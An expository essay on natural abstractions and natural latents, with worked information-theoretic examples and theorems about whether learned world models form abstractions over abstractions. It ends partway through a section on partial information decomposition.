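# Second-order natural abstractions: do learned world models form abstractions over abstractions?

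## Natural abstractions and the question of a second level

The natural abstraction hypothesis has two parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, so a few numbers can summarize it. The second is that a wide variety of learners, human and artificial, will come to use roughly the same summaries. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the hypothesis in a project description. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* (2022), a topic page on an online forum, uses his wording.

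A litre of water in a kettle contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but a person who wants tea needs only the temperature and the volume. Almost nothing else about the molecules has an effect at arm's length. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a cook, a chemist and a learning algorithm that each studied kettles from scratch would therefore all end up tracking temperature. In a summary hosted by the Topos Institute, Wentworth extends this to most human concepts, and adds that something like it must hold fairly often for science to work as it does.

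In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth uses "abstraction" only for the structure of the world and treats a learner's internal organisation as a separate matter. On this usage, the claim that a learner's internal organisation mirrors the abstractions in the world needs its own support. *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) also distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from one particular mathematical account of what an abstraction is, so a reader can accept the first while doubting the second.

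### Information, latent variables and natural latents

The mathematics rests on a few standard measures. A random variable is a quantity whose value an observer is unsure of, together with a probability for each value it might take. Entropy measures how unsure the observer is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once the observer has seen X. If it is zero, X settles Y completely. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty that X removes:

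I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Suppose a tree is equally likely to be a fir, a pine, an oak or an acacia. Its species then has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing whether it has needles narrows the species to two candidates, which leaves 1 bit of entropy, so the presence of needles and the species share 1 bit of mutual information.

A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that no one observes directly but that a model includes to explain the observed data. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a latent that helps explain its rolls. Many different latents can usually explain the same data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) single out those that meet two conditions over a set of observed variables X₁, …, Xₙ.

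The mediation condition is that once the latent Λ is known, the variables carry no further information about each other:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ]

The redundancy condition is that an observer can work out Λ even when some of the variables are missing. Wentworth and Lorell use a strict form of it, in which any single variable has to be enough, up to a small error ε:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

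A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. Mediation can also be approximate. For two variables, the error is the mutual information they still share after Λ is known.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024), a forum post by Wentworth, gives a toy case where both conditions are easy to see. Alice draws purple and green lines at random. She sends Bob a copy with only the green lines, and Bob makes a picture that combines them with random lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures. They can be recovered from either picture, and once they are known, the rest of Alice's picture gives no information about the rest of Bob's. Neither condition is enough by itself. Alice's whole picture also mediates, trivially, but nobody could recover it from Bob's. The fact that there are more than ten green lines can be recovered from both pictures, but it leaves much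 of the detail they share unexplained.

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result (heads or tails, whichever came up more), then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Someone who has seen only the second batch has about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, down from 1 bit before seeing anything. Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within roughly 0.03, so about 6% of possible coins are close enough to fair for the two medians to disagree readily. The median is therefore redundant to a good approximation. It does not mediate well, since two coins that both favour heads can favour them to very different degrees. The bias does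 mediate, and because each long batch yields nearly the same estimate of it, the bias is an approximate natural latent.

Whether a natural latent exists depends on which variables one starts from. A single dog is a poor guide to dogs in general, so the general properties of dogs fail the redundancy condition over individual animals. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* instead uses random sets of 1,000 or 10,000 dogs as the variables, since each set is large enough to give a decent estimate of what dogs are like. Some collections of variables have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that, in the exact case, one exists only if the same quantity can be computed from each variable separately and the variables are independent given that quantity. Temperature comes close to meeting these conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, but there is no general reason to expect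 an arbitrary set of concepts to come close.

### World models

A learner that holds many latents, connected to one another, has a world model: the part of its internal state that represents what the world contains and how it behaves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the term a narrower sense that experimenters can test. They cut a neural network in two at an intermediate layer. The first half, f₁, turns the input into a long list of numbers, the network's activations, and the second half turns the activations into an output. Write α for the process by which a state of the world w produces the input. The network contains a world model if there is a simple readout g, typically a linear function, such that

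g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. Camera images go in, motor commands come out, and somewhere between them one can read off the robot's place on a floor plan.

Good performance is not evidence of a world model under this definition. A lookup table could predict every board position in noughts and crosses, but few people would say that it models the game. The definition covers only the state of the world at a given moment and leaves the effects of actions for later work.

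The best-known candidate is from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a variant of GPT, a type of language model, to predict legal moves in Othello. The network had no prior knowledge of the rules, but its activations encoded the state of the board. This result is striking, but it concerns first-order content, because a board is a flat arrangement of squares and nothing in it corresponds to a category whose members are categories.

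### Where the second-order question comes from

Thane Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (online by 15 February 2023) contains an early statement of the question. Its main argument is that, for alignment, people who could read and edit an AI system's world model would not need to understand the rest of the system. Ruthenis then discusses how a world model organises its concepts, imagining a learner that meets many trees of one species and computes a "first-order" abstraction of that species. The learner does the same for other species. It can then abstract over the set of species abstractions, and so on up the taxonomic ranks to a general concept of a tree.

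Ruthenis labels most of this part of the post as personal speculation and offers no proof or experiment in it. Ruthenis also notes the complication that the same people can be grouped by country, profession or political movement, and these groupings lead to hierarchies that do not fit together.

The link to natural latents came in a later comment, written after *Natural Latents: The Concepts* was published on 20 March 2024. In it, Ruthenis called "a tree" a second-order natural latent, one that holds over tree types and not over individual trees, because two firs have more in common than being trees. This turned a loose picture of ladders and ranks into a claim that researchers could check against the two conditions. Little other work uses "second-order" in this sense, and most of the relevant evidence comes from researchers who were studying other questions.

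### Categories over categories, and abstractions over rules

"An abstraction over abstractions" can mean two things. In Ruthenis's example, the inputs are categories of objects (fir, oak and acacia), and the output is another category of objects, tree. Trees can be described in the same general way as the inputs, as having trunks, growing slowly and needing light. Every fir is a tree, so whatever is true of trees in general should be true of firs.

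The inputs can also be rules. In both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force, the force falls with the square of the distance. This summary of the two laws describes a form that a law can take, rather than a category that planets or electrons belong to. It also has a different practical use, which is to narrow down what a third, unfamiliar law might look like before much data has come in. Ruthenis seems to have drawn a related distinction in a post from about February 2025, which LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page lists as *Abstract Mathematical Concepts vs. Abstractions Over Real-World Systems*. A learner could be good at forming categories over categories and poor at abstracting over rules, or the reverse, so evidence for one does not carry over to the other.

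Both differ from the relation of parts to wholes. Ruthenis's post notes that the concept of a tree also has links to wood and cells, which make up trees, and to forests, which trees make up. "Cell, tree, forest" is a different sort of hierarchy from "this fir, fir, tree", although the word "level" encourages treating them as the same. A fir is an example of a tree, whereas a tree is part of a forest. One can learn a fair amount about trees in general by studying firs alone, but a forest's density or canopy closure depends on many trees together and cannot be recovered from a single tree.

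Some proposals combine the two relations. A comment under *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests that the lowest abstractions might summarise the smallest elements of a system, as molecules summarise atoms, while higher ones summarise only the abstractions below them. If so, the first step would be composition, and only later steps would be second-order in the sense that matters here. Finding that a network represents both atoms and molecules, or both words and sentences, is not evidence that it forms abstractions over abstractions.

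### Four tests

A researcher must show four separate things to establish that a neural network has a second-order natural abstraction. The table lists them for the concept "tree".

| Test | What has to hold | A typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | An observer can read "tree" from the network's activations | Fit a probe, a simple function from activations to the concept |
| Construction | The network computes "tree" from lower-level concepts such as "fir" and "oak", and not straight from the input | Suppress the lower-level concepts and see whether "tree" goes with them |
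| Use | A change to "tree" changes what the network infers about firs and oaks | Edit the concept, then query its members |
| Convergence | Independently trained learners have the same concept | Compare the concept across networks, or between networks and people |

Presence is the easiest to establish but also the easiest to overrate, because the concept is sometimes already in the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that simple counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear map of things like countries and their capitals, so a network that reads text may pass such a map along without computing it. They call a world model "learned" only if no comparably simple function can extract it from the raw input. Construction is a more demanding test. An image network might respond to the outline of a trunk and crown, computed from pixels through many layers, without representing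 fir or oak. Its "tree" would be learned, and a probe would find it, but it would be a broad first-order abstraction over individual trees. To establish construction, an experimenter has to show how the network forms the concept as well as that the concept is present.

A network can also represent a concept without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network whose activations fall into two blocks, with the world model in one and the rest of the computation drawing only on the other. An observer could read the world model from the first block but would learn nothing about why the network produces its output. Researchers can test whether a network uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the output changes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg discuss an earlier experiment in which Radford and colleagues found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. The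 network wrote negative text when they held the neuron at a low value and positive text when they held it at a high one. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has a Linear Emergent World Representation* reports a similar result for the Othello network, whose internal board researchers can intervene on as well as read. That result is partial, since later studies found that the network also relies on brittle shortcuts.

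A network uses a second-order abstraction such as "tree" in the required sense only if edits to that concept carry over to the individual species beneath it. Similarly, someone who hears that a new disease attacks all trees will worry about the firs in the garden. Ruthenis's post mentions a discouraging case, in which edited facts about cheese did not spread to particular kinds of cheese. An edit that merely makes the network write the word "tree" more often would show that the concept affects the network's output, but not that changes to it carry over to the species.

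Convergence is a further step because equally good predictions can rest on different internals, a problem that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. In their setting, two agents make the same predictions about some set of observables, though perhaps not about others, and can still choose different latents. One agent could use the whole of one observation as its latent, which satisfies mediation perfectly but summarises nothing. Their theorem guarantees translation from one agent to the other only for latents that are natural. In a less contrived case, two networks could sort the same tree species differently, one into conifers and broadleaves, the other into evergreens and deciduous trees. They would group the larch with different trees, because it is a conifer that drops its needles in autumn. Both networks could build their groupings from species concepts and use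 them to draw sound conclusions about new trees, but their second levels would still contain different abstractions.

Passing a later test does not guarantee passing the earlier ones either. A network can make good use of a "tree" concept that it computed directly from pixels. Two networks that learned from the same text may share a readable "tree" concept that neither uses, because the word counts in the text contain it.

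## Natural latents over natural latents

Ruthenis claims that no natural latent exists over all individual trees, but that "a tree" is a natural latent over the tree species. We can check both claims by counting bits in a small imaginary forest.

### A forest of six trees

The forest contains two firs, two acacias and two elms. A learner knows how the forest is organised but not what its trees are like, so it treats each tree as a string of unknown bits. Three of those bits, G, are the same in every tree and represent what trees in general are like. The two firs also share 2 bits, F, which represent what firs are like. The acacias likewise share 2 bits, A, and the elms share 2 bits, E. Each tree has 4 further bits of its own for details such as the angle of a branch. If all these bits are independent fair coin flips, a single tree has 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 bits of entropy and the whole forest has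 3 + 6 + 24 = 33.

The obvious candidate for a natural latent over the six trees is G. It satisfies redundancy perfectly, since the learner can read it off any one tree, but it does not mediate. Once the learner knows G, each fir still has 6 unknown bits, while the two firs together have only 10, because they have F in common:

I(fir 1; fir 2 | G) = 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 bits

A learner who knows only what trees in general are like can therefore still find out about one fir by looking at the other. Adding F, A and E to the latent removes this overlap, because then only the private bits remain unknown. But a fir carries no information about what is special to acacias or elms, so redundancy fails instead:

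H(G, F, A, E | fir 1) = H(A) + H(E) = 4 bits

Nothing in between works either. Firs and acacias share only G, so anything the learner can infer from each of them must be part of G, and no part of G accounts for the 2 extra bits that the firs share.

The 5-bit pair (G, F) can be read off either of the two firs and leaves only private bits unexplained, so it is the natural latent for "fir". The latents for "acacia" and "elm" are (G, A) and (G, E). If these three latents replace the trees as the variables, the learner can read G off each of them. Given G, the remaining parts F, A and E are independent, so G is an exact natural latent over the species latents, as Ruthenis claimed. G did not make the individual trees independent because the two firs shared the bits in F, but only one species latent contains those bits.

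Other ways of dividing the same forest give other answers:

| Variables | Natural latent | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The two firs | G, F | 5 bits |
| All six trees, taken separately | None | – |
| One fir, one acacia and one elm | G | 3 bits |
| The pair of firs, the pair of acacias and the pair of elms | G | 3 bits |
| Two halves of the forest, each with one tree of every species | G, F, A, E | 9 bits |
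| The three species latents | G | 3 bits |

The mixed halves matter because they resemble Wentworth's method for dogs, in which each variable was a large random set of animals. A large random set of trees will contain every species. Two such sets share all the information about what firs, acacias and elms are like, so the natural latent over them is a catalogue of all the species. The catalogue includes G but doesn't separate it from the rest. Random sampling can therefore find "dog", but it can't alone distinguish "tree" from "all the kinds of tree there are".

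Relaxing the redundancy condition also yields the catalogue. A comment under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a forum post from August 2025, distinguishes strong redundancy, the form used so far, from weak redundancy, where the learner may need all but one of the variables. Any five of the six trees include at least one of each species, so they reveal G, F, A and E. Under weak redundancy, the six trees do have a 9-bit natural latent. The first half of Ruthenis's claim therefore depends on strong redundancy.

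### Is "second-order" only a choice of variables?

Two rows of the table suggest an objection. G is already an ordinary natural latent over one fir, one acacia and one elm, and over the three same-species pairs. A learner could apparently go straight from trees to "tree" without forming any concept of a species. If so, "second-order" would describe the choice of variables rather than a special kind of abstraction.

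The objection is correct about the definitions, since mediation and redundancy are the same two conditions at both levels. The two routes also often give the same latent. Suppose that trees of different species are linked only through their species latents. Then any natural latent G over the species latents is also a natural latent over the groups of trees. Redundancy carries down to the trees because the learner can read the fir latent off a fir, and G off the fir latent. Mediation carries down because the species latents are independent given G, and so, by the assumption, are the groups of trees.

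But trees of different species can have other things in common. A fir and an elm that grow side by side might both bear the marks of the same storm. Suppose each of a tree's 4 private bits is now shared with one of its four neighbours of other species, with a different bit for each pair. The two firs still have only G and F in common, so the species latents are the same as before, and G is still an exact natural latent over them. However, G is no longer a natural latent over the trees themselves, however they are selected or grouped. Any two trees of different species share 1 bit beyond G, and any two of the same species share 2, so two separate groups of whole trees always have something in common besides G. The learner can isolate "tree" only after replacing the trees with summaries that leave out the storms.

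Species latents are functions of the trees, and so are just another choice of variables, as a defender of the objection could point out. But a learner needs the first-level abstractions to make this choice, and "second-order" doesn't have to mean more than that.

The direct route is difficult in practice even in the original forest. Only 8 of the 20 ways to pick three of the six trees give one tree of each species. The other 12 include two trees of the same species, and then G does not mediate. A learner that cannot tell species apart will usually compare the wrong trees, so it needs species concepts or a substitute such as labels.

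The comment on strong and weak redundancy under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* also proposes making this a general procedure, in which a learner adds each good natural latent it finds to its pool of variables, so that later latents can be functions of earlier ones. The commenter's reason is that lower-level abstractions make the higher-level ones easier to compute. The proposal is a suggestion for future work, without proof, but it correctly treats "second-order" as a description of how a learner can arrive at G. The same G may be reachable in other ways, so finding G inside a network is weak evidence that the network reached it through species. The construction test therefore needs its own experiment.

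### The agreement theorem

Would two learners that both form second-level abstractions form the same ones? Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem answers this for ordinary natural latents. In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on where one observable ends and the other begins. Each agent has a latent that mediates between the observables. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

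The "if" part rests on one inequality. For any discrete variables X₁, X₂, Z and C,

H(Z | C) ≤ H(Z | X₁) + H(Z | X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | C)

Read Z as Alice's latent and C as Bob's. The left side is what Bob's latent leaves open about Alice's. The first two terms on the right are the redundancy errors of her latent, and the third is the mediation error of his. If all three are zero, Bob's latent settles Alice's completely. The proof takes four steps:

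1. Split the uncertainty about Z into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that it would not: H(Z | C) = I(Z; X₁ | C) + H(Z | X₁, C).
2. The second part is at most H(Z | X₁), because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average.
3. The first part can only grow if X₂ joins Z, so it is at most I(X₁; X₂ | C) + I(X₁; Z | X₂, C).
4. The last of these terms is at most H(Z | X₂), because nothing can remove more uncertainty about Z than there is.

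Adding the pieces gives the inequality. Wentworth and Lorell write the same bound as ε_med + 2ε_red and prove it with diagrams. An earlier post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, gives the intuition by describing Bob's latent as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Any information present at both ends must have gone through the pipe.

A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest latent that can be read off each observable. In the example of the two firs, the whole of fir 1 is also a mediator but has 9 bits, and G alone can also be read off each fir but has only 3. The natural latent (G, F) has 5 bits. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two are the same apart from labelling.

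For the "only if" part, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each mediates trivially. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The inequality also shows that the six trees have no natural latent, even if small errors are allowed. Suppose some latent Λ has a redundancy error of at most ε for every tree. G mediates perfectly between a fir and an acacia, so H(Λ | G) ≤ 2ε. Λ can then account for at most 2ε of the 2 bits in F, so the two firs still share at least 2 − 2ε bits once Λ is known. The redundancy and mediation errors therefore cannot both be below two-thirds of a bit.

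The bound tends to be loose. In the example of Carol's biased coin, the median's redundancy error was 0.058 bits, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median of a batch. They leave it to the reader to show that this bound can be tightened to 0.058 bits, which follows because the median has no error relative to the batch Carol computed it from. A direct calculation puts the uncertainty at roughly 0.04 bits, about a third of the general bound.

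The theorem assumes that the agents have suitable latents and does not show that learners will form them. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuitive argument that they will. A system that must predict some observables from others, and can pass on only a little information, benefits from passing on the smallest mediator. A system whose reasoning must still work after the loss of any one input benefits from tracking what is present in all of them. Both pressures could also act at the second level. A learner that uses its fir concept to make predictions about acacias needs only the 3 bits of G, and passing on all 5 bits of the concept would not improve those predictions. Whether trained networks are under enough pressure of this kind to form such latents is an empirical question.

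### Corrections to the approximate versions

Real latents are approximate, and this has caused most of the theory's problems. Some of these problems concern two definitions of a natural latent. In the deterministic version, which the theorem above uses, each observable nearly determines the latent. In the stochastic version, each observable only has to contain all the information that the other has about the latent, so the latent may include some randomness that no observable reveals. For example, Alice's concept of a fir could be (G, F) plus the result of a private coin toss. This satisfies the stochastic conditions, but Bob cannot recover the result of the toss from anything he knows.

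The Wentworth and Lorell paper of March 2025 used stochastic latents, which made its guarantee weaker. Wentworth and Lorell later described the result as having an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. They wanted to show that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one exists too, so they could drop the stochastic version without losing anything. This is easy to prove when the conditions hold exactly, but the approximate case was so hard that they offered a bounty for it.

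A discussion under *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror fogs and whether a person there has goose pimples. Suppose that once the temperature is known, neither fact helps predict the other, and that once either fact is known, the other gives no further information about the temperature. Neither fact determines the exact temperature, so temperature is a stochastic latent. A deterministic replacement would record only whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. One commenter notes that the example works only if mirrors fog and skin reacts over roughly the same range.

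The post's proof for the approximate case had an invalid step that its authors could not repair. By then Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten their paper around deterministic latents. The agreement theorem survived because its proof starts from deterministic latents and never uses the conversion, but it is no longer assured to cover every case where someone finds a stochastic latent. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* collected some partial results. One is that three simple latents are available for any pair of variables: a constant, a copy of the first variable and a copy of the second. Their errors give an upper bound on the error of the best deterministic latent. This bound can be very high. For the two firs it is 4 bits, although (G, F) has no error.

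A new proof followed in August 2026, and Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, has checked this one. It shows that, for two observables, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a fixed multiple of the total error of any stochastic one. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and later contributions reduced it to 96. Numerical experiments suggest the true value is near 2. With a multiple of 96, a stochastic latent must have a total error of about 0.0001 bits or less to guarantee a deterministic one with a total error of at most 0.01 bits.

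A separate weakness is the premise that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that even a tiny difference in their predictions can give them very different natural latents, if it concerns a rare event that would carry a lot of information. For example, Alice believes that two files, each of 10,000 random bits, are unrelated. Bob agrees, except that he allows a chance of one in a thousand that the second file is a copy of the first. The probabilities they give to any event differ by at most 0.001. Alice's natural latent is a constant, because for her the files have nothing in common. Bob's is "the contents, if one file is a copy, and otherwise nothing". It mediates perfectly, and its redundancy error is only 0.011 bits, because either file determines everything about it except whether copying took place. But its entropy is about 10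 bits, and Alice's latent accounts for none of it.

### Carrying agreement up a level

Wentworth and Lorell state the theorem for a single level. Extending it to a second level takes a few more lines, but each premise needs a counterpart at that level.

Alice and Bob must still make the same predictions about the trees. They don't also have to agree on how likely various species latents are, because shared predictions about trees are enough to combine their models into one joint distribution. We sample from it by drawing a forest from the distribution they agree on, then drawing Alice's latents from her model given that forest, and Bob's from his. All the quantities below refer to this joint distribution.

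Their first-level latents must also match. Alice's "fir" has to be nearly a function of Bob's "fir", and likewise for the other species. This follows from the original theorem if both agents have natural latents over the same trees.

Finally, Alice's "tree" and Bob's "tree" must be latents over the same species latents, although the proof needs only two species that belong to both groups. So if Alice has an exact natural latent over the conifers and Bob has one over the evergreens, the two latents must carry the same information, because both groups contain firs and pines. If two groupings that overlap in this way pick out different information, at least one of them has no exact natural latent.

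Now let the latents be discrete, and let every redundancy and mediation error inside each agent's own model be at most d bits. Write e(k) for the most that one agent's latent at level k can leave open about the other's. At the first level, put two firs into the inequality as X₁ and X₂. Each of the three terms is at most d, so

e(1) ≤ 3d

For the next level up, let Z be Alice's latent at level k + 1 and C be Bob's. For X₁ and X₂ take two of Bob's latents at level k, such as his "fir" and his "acacia". His own mediation error bounds the last term, I(X₁; X₂ | C), by d. The other two terms take an extra step, because Alice's "tree" is a summary of her species concepts and not of his. To get from Bob's "fir" to Alice's "tree", one first recovers Alice's "fir", which leaves at most e(k) bits open, and then reads "tree" off it, which leaves at most d more. Each of the two terms is therefore at most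 d + e(k), and

e(k + 1) ≤ 3d + 2e(k)

The solution is e(k) ≤ 3d(2ᵏ − 1). For d = 0.01, the bound is 0.03 bits at the first level, 0.09 at the second and 0.21 at the third. If d is zero, agreement is exact at every level.

These amounts may be easier to understand as error rates. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses "approximately determined" to mean only that the remaining entropy is close to zero, and its footnote leaves open whether this implies agreement with high probability. For discrete variables it does, because by a standard inequality the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the remaining entropy in bits. Someone who knew Bob's latent could therefore guess Alice's correctly at least 95.5% of the time at the second level and 89.5% at the third.

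The bound is a worst case that adds up errors as though they never overlapped, and no one has measured errors growing in this way. In some cases errors shrink from one level to the next. Suppose Alice attaches a private coin toss to each of her species concepts. Each of Bob's species concepts then leaves 1 bit of Alice's matching concept undetermined, so d is 1 bit and the bound at the second level is 9 bits. But the coin tosses are independent of one another, so they count as private detail at the second level. G is still the natural latent over Alice's species concepts, and she and Bob agree on it exactly.

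Under one further assumption the doubling disappears. Suppose that, in each agent's model, trees of different species are linked only through the latents above them, as in the original forest and unlike the forest with the storms. One can then apply the inequality to a fir and an acacia directly and skip Bob's species concepts. A single fir leaves at most 2d bits open about Alice's "tree", d for each step up. Bob's "tree" leaves the fir and the acacia sharing at most d bits, because anything they share has to pass through his species latents. The total is 5d. At level k the same argument gives (2k + 1)d, which grows by a fixed amount per level:

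| Level | General bound, d = 0.01 | Bound if groups interact only through their latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| 2 | 0.09 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 3 | 0.21 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 7 | 3.81 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 10 | 30.69 bits | 0.21 bits |

By the seventh level the general bound exceeds 3 bits, so it would guarantee nothing for a latent the size of G. With the extra assumption, the bound is only 0.21 bits even after ten levels. So how well agreement persists over many levels depends a good deal on how much members of different groups share that their categories don't capture.

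Both bounds take d as given, and d may be harder to keep small at higher levels. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, so they put many observations into each variable, treating 1,000 rolls of a die, for example, as two batches of 500. Batches also make strong redundancy easier to satisfy, since 500 rolls reveal a die's bias far better than one roll does. A learner can form large batches of firs, but there are far fewer species than trees. Suppose each of the 3 bits in G has a 10% chance of being reversed in any given species. A single species latent then leaves 1.41 bits of uncertainty about G. Batches of three species leave 0.41 bits, and getting below 0.01 takes batches of ten, which requires at least twenty species to form two batches.

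Larger batches also loosen the general bound. Using one of Bob's batches requires translating all ten of his species concepts into Alice's, and each translation can leave e(1) bits of uncertainty. The second-level bound becomes 3d + 20e(1), which for d = 0.01 is 0.63 bits instead of 0.09.

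## Building a whole hierarchy, and why there may be several

In the forest example, the division into species was given. A learner that starts from unsorted variables has to work out which groups of variables have something in common and how those groups are arranged. Ruthenis proposed a procedure for this in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* (2025). The procedure is meant to find the shortest lossless description of a set of variables.

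### From six products to a hierarchy

One of Ruthenis's illustrations is the stock of a toy shop. To put numbers on it, suppose the shop sells a toy ambulance, a toy racing car, a brick car, a brick castle, a brick ship, and an umbrella. All six products share 2 bits, P. The five toys share 3 more bits, T. The three cars share 2 bits, C, and the three brick sets share 2 bits, B. Each product also has 3 private bits, and all the bits are independent fair coin flips. The brick car is both a car and a brick set, so it has 12 bits. The other toys have 10 each, and the umbrella has 5. Describing the six products separately would take 57 bits, although their joint entropy is 27 bits.

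The procedure has five steps:

1. List every subset of the products. Six products have 63 non-empty subsets.
2. For each subset, find the information that every member contains. All six products share P (2 bits), the toys share P and T (5 bits), and the cars share P, T and C (7 bits). Any two of the cars share the same 7 bits.
3. Remove from each subset's information whatever a larger subset containing it also shares. This leaves T for the toys, C for the cars and B for the brick sets. A pair of cars is left with nothing, because all three cars share those 7 bits.
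4. Delete the empty terms. Only 10 of the 63 subsets still have anything: the four that share P, T, C and B, and the six single products with their private bits.
5. Place one term above another if its subset contains the other's subset. P is above T, and T is above both C and B, but neither C nor B is above the other.

The ten remaining terms add up to exactly 27 bits. Ruthenis calls them abstraction factors and warns that a factor may not be a concept by itself. C contains only what distinguishes cars from toys in general, so it can be as uninformative as "a third heavier than usual" is to someone who doesn't know the usual weight. To get "toy car", the learner has to add back everything above C, which gives the 7 bits (P, T, C). Ruthenis calls this a restored variable, and step 2 produced it before step 3 removed the overlaps.

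The number of levels varies across the hierarchy. The ambulance has three shared factors above its private bits and the umbrella has one. P is at the third level counting up from the ambulance and at the first counting up from the umbrella, so "second-order" describes a position relative to particular things below. Ruthenis compares Earth, which has cells, organisms and societies, with Mars, which has fewer layers of organisation. A learner therefore can't move up one level everywhere just by ignoring a little more detail.

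A factor becomes a natural latent only when certain other factors are held fixed. "Toy car" and "brick toy" both contain T, but they also both contain P, so T alone leaves 2 shared bits unexplained. Once P is fixed, T satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Sometimes a factor on another branch must be fixed too. If the shop sold a second brick car, the two brick cars would share B, and C would be a natural latent over the individual cars only with P, T and B all fixed. Holding factors fixed also gives another way to find "tree" in the forest. G failed as a latent over the six individual trees, but it succeeds once F, A and E are fixed. To fix them, the learner needs to know what each species is like.

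With the same structure, editing a concept would mean changing one factor and rebuilding whatever depends on it. Ruthenis gives the example of separating a photograph into factors, changing the one for lighting, and putting the photograph back together. In the shop, changing T would alter all five toys but not the umbrella. A network that stored its knowledge in this form and rebuilt each member from the factors above it would pass the use test.

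### Information that no single variable carries

The toy shop contains no synergistic information, which several variables carry jointly and none of them carries alone. The standard example is exclusive or, written XOR. Let X and Y be independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing X leaves Z at even odds, and so does knowing Y, but the two together settle it:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; Y) = 0, while I(Z; X, Y) = 1 bit

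Ruthenis defines a set's synergistic variable as the one that gives the most information about the whole set while giving none about any smaller part.

Many everyday concepts seem to need something like this. Nobody can recognise a dog from one of its atoms, so "dog" is not redundant over atoms. A skull, a strand of DNA or a bark is enough to identify one, and each is a pattern across many atoms. Ruthenis therefore proposes that "dog" is a natural latent over functions of synergistic variables. Even a dog's head identifies a dog only if the observer already knows that the object is an ordinary animal, since it could be part of a statue. Learning a high-level fact can thus make lower-level variables redundant with each other. In the XOR example, likewise, X and Y share no information at first, but once Z is known, each determines the other.

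The strict definition may be too narrow for this purpose, because it doesn't allow any part short of the whole to reveal the synergistic variable. Another of Ruthenis's examples is a grid of 10,000 cells in which eight adjacent cells are always lit, and the synergistic variable is the shape of the lit region. A single cell reveals almost nothing about the shape. But because exactly eight cells are lit, anyone who has seen 9,999 cells can work out the last one, and therefore the shape. Similarly, high-level features often can't be recognized from small parts of a system but are clear from large ones.

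Ruthenis includes synergy by computing a synergistic variable for every subset, adding them all to the pool, and running the steps above on the larger pool. This counts some information twice. X and Y have 2 bits of entropy between them, but the pool now contains X, Y and Z, which take 3 bits to describe separately. Step 3 removes nothing, because no two of the three share any information. With three independent bits, the pool grows to 7 one-bit variables, and with ten it grows to 1,023. The procedure is meant to find the shortest description, but adding these variables makes the description much longer. Ruthenis calls this an "unsolved fatal problem/small inconvenience" and suggests that the totals might balance if learned laws also counted as variables.

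The search is also far too large. With synergy included, the six products give a pool of up to 63 variables, which has about 9 billion billion subsets. A practical learner would need rules of thumb for choosing which groups to try. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, Ruthenis treats finding these rules as part of the broader, unsolved problem of how to collect samples that all come from the same stable structure.

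### The link to partial information decomposition

Ruthenis noticed that the procedure closely resembles an existing framework, partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced. PID divides the information that some source variables give about a target into separate parts. For two sources S₁ and S₂ and a target V, the parts must satisfy:

I(S₁, S₂; V) = redundant + unique to S₁ + unique to S₂ + synergistic

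I(S₁; V) = redundant + unique to S₁

I(S₂; V) = redundant + unique to S₂

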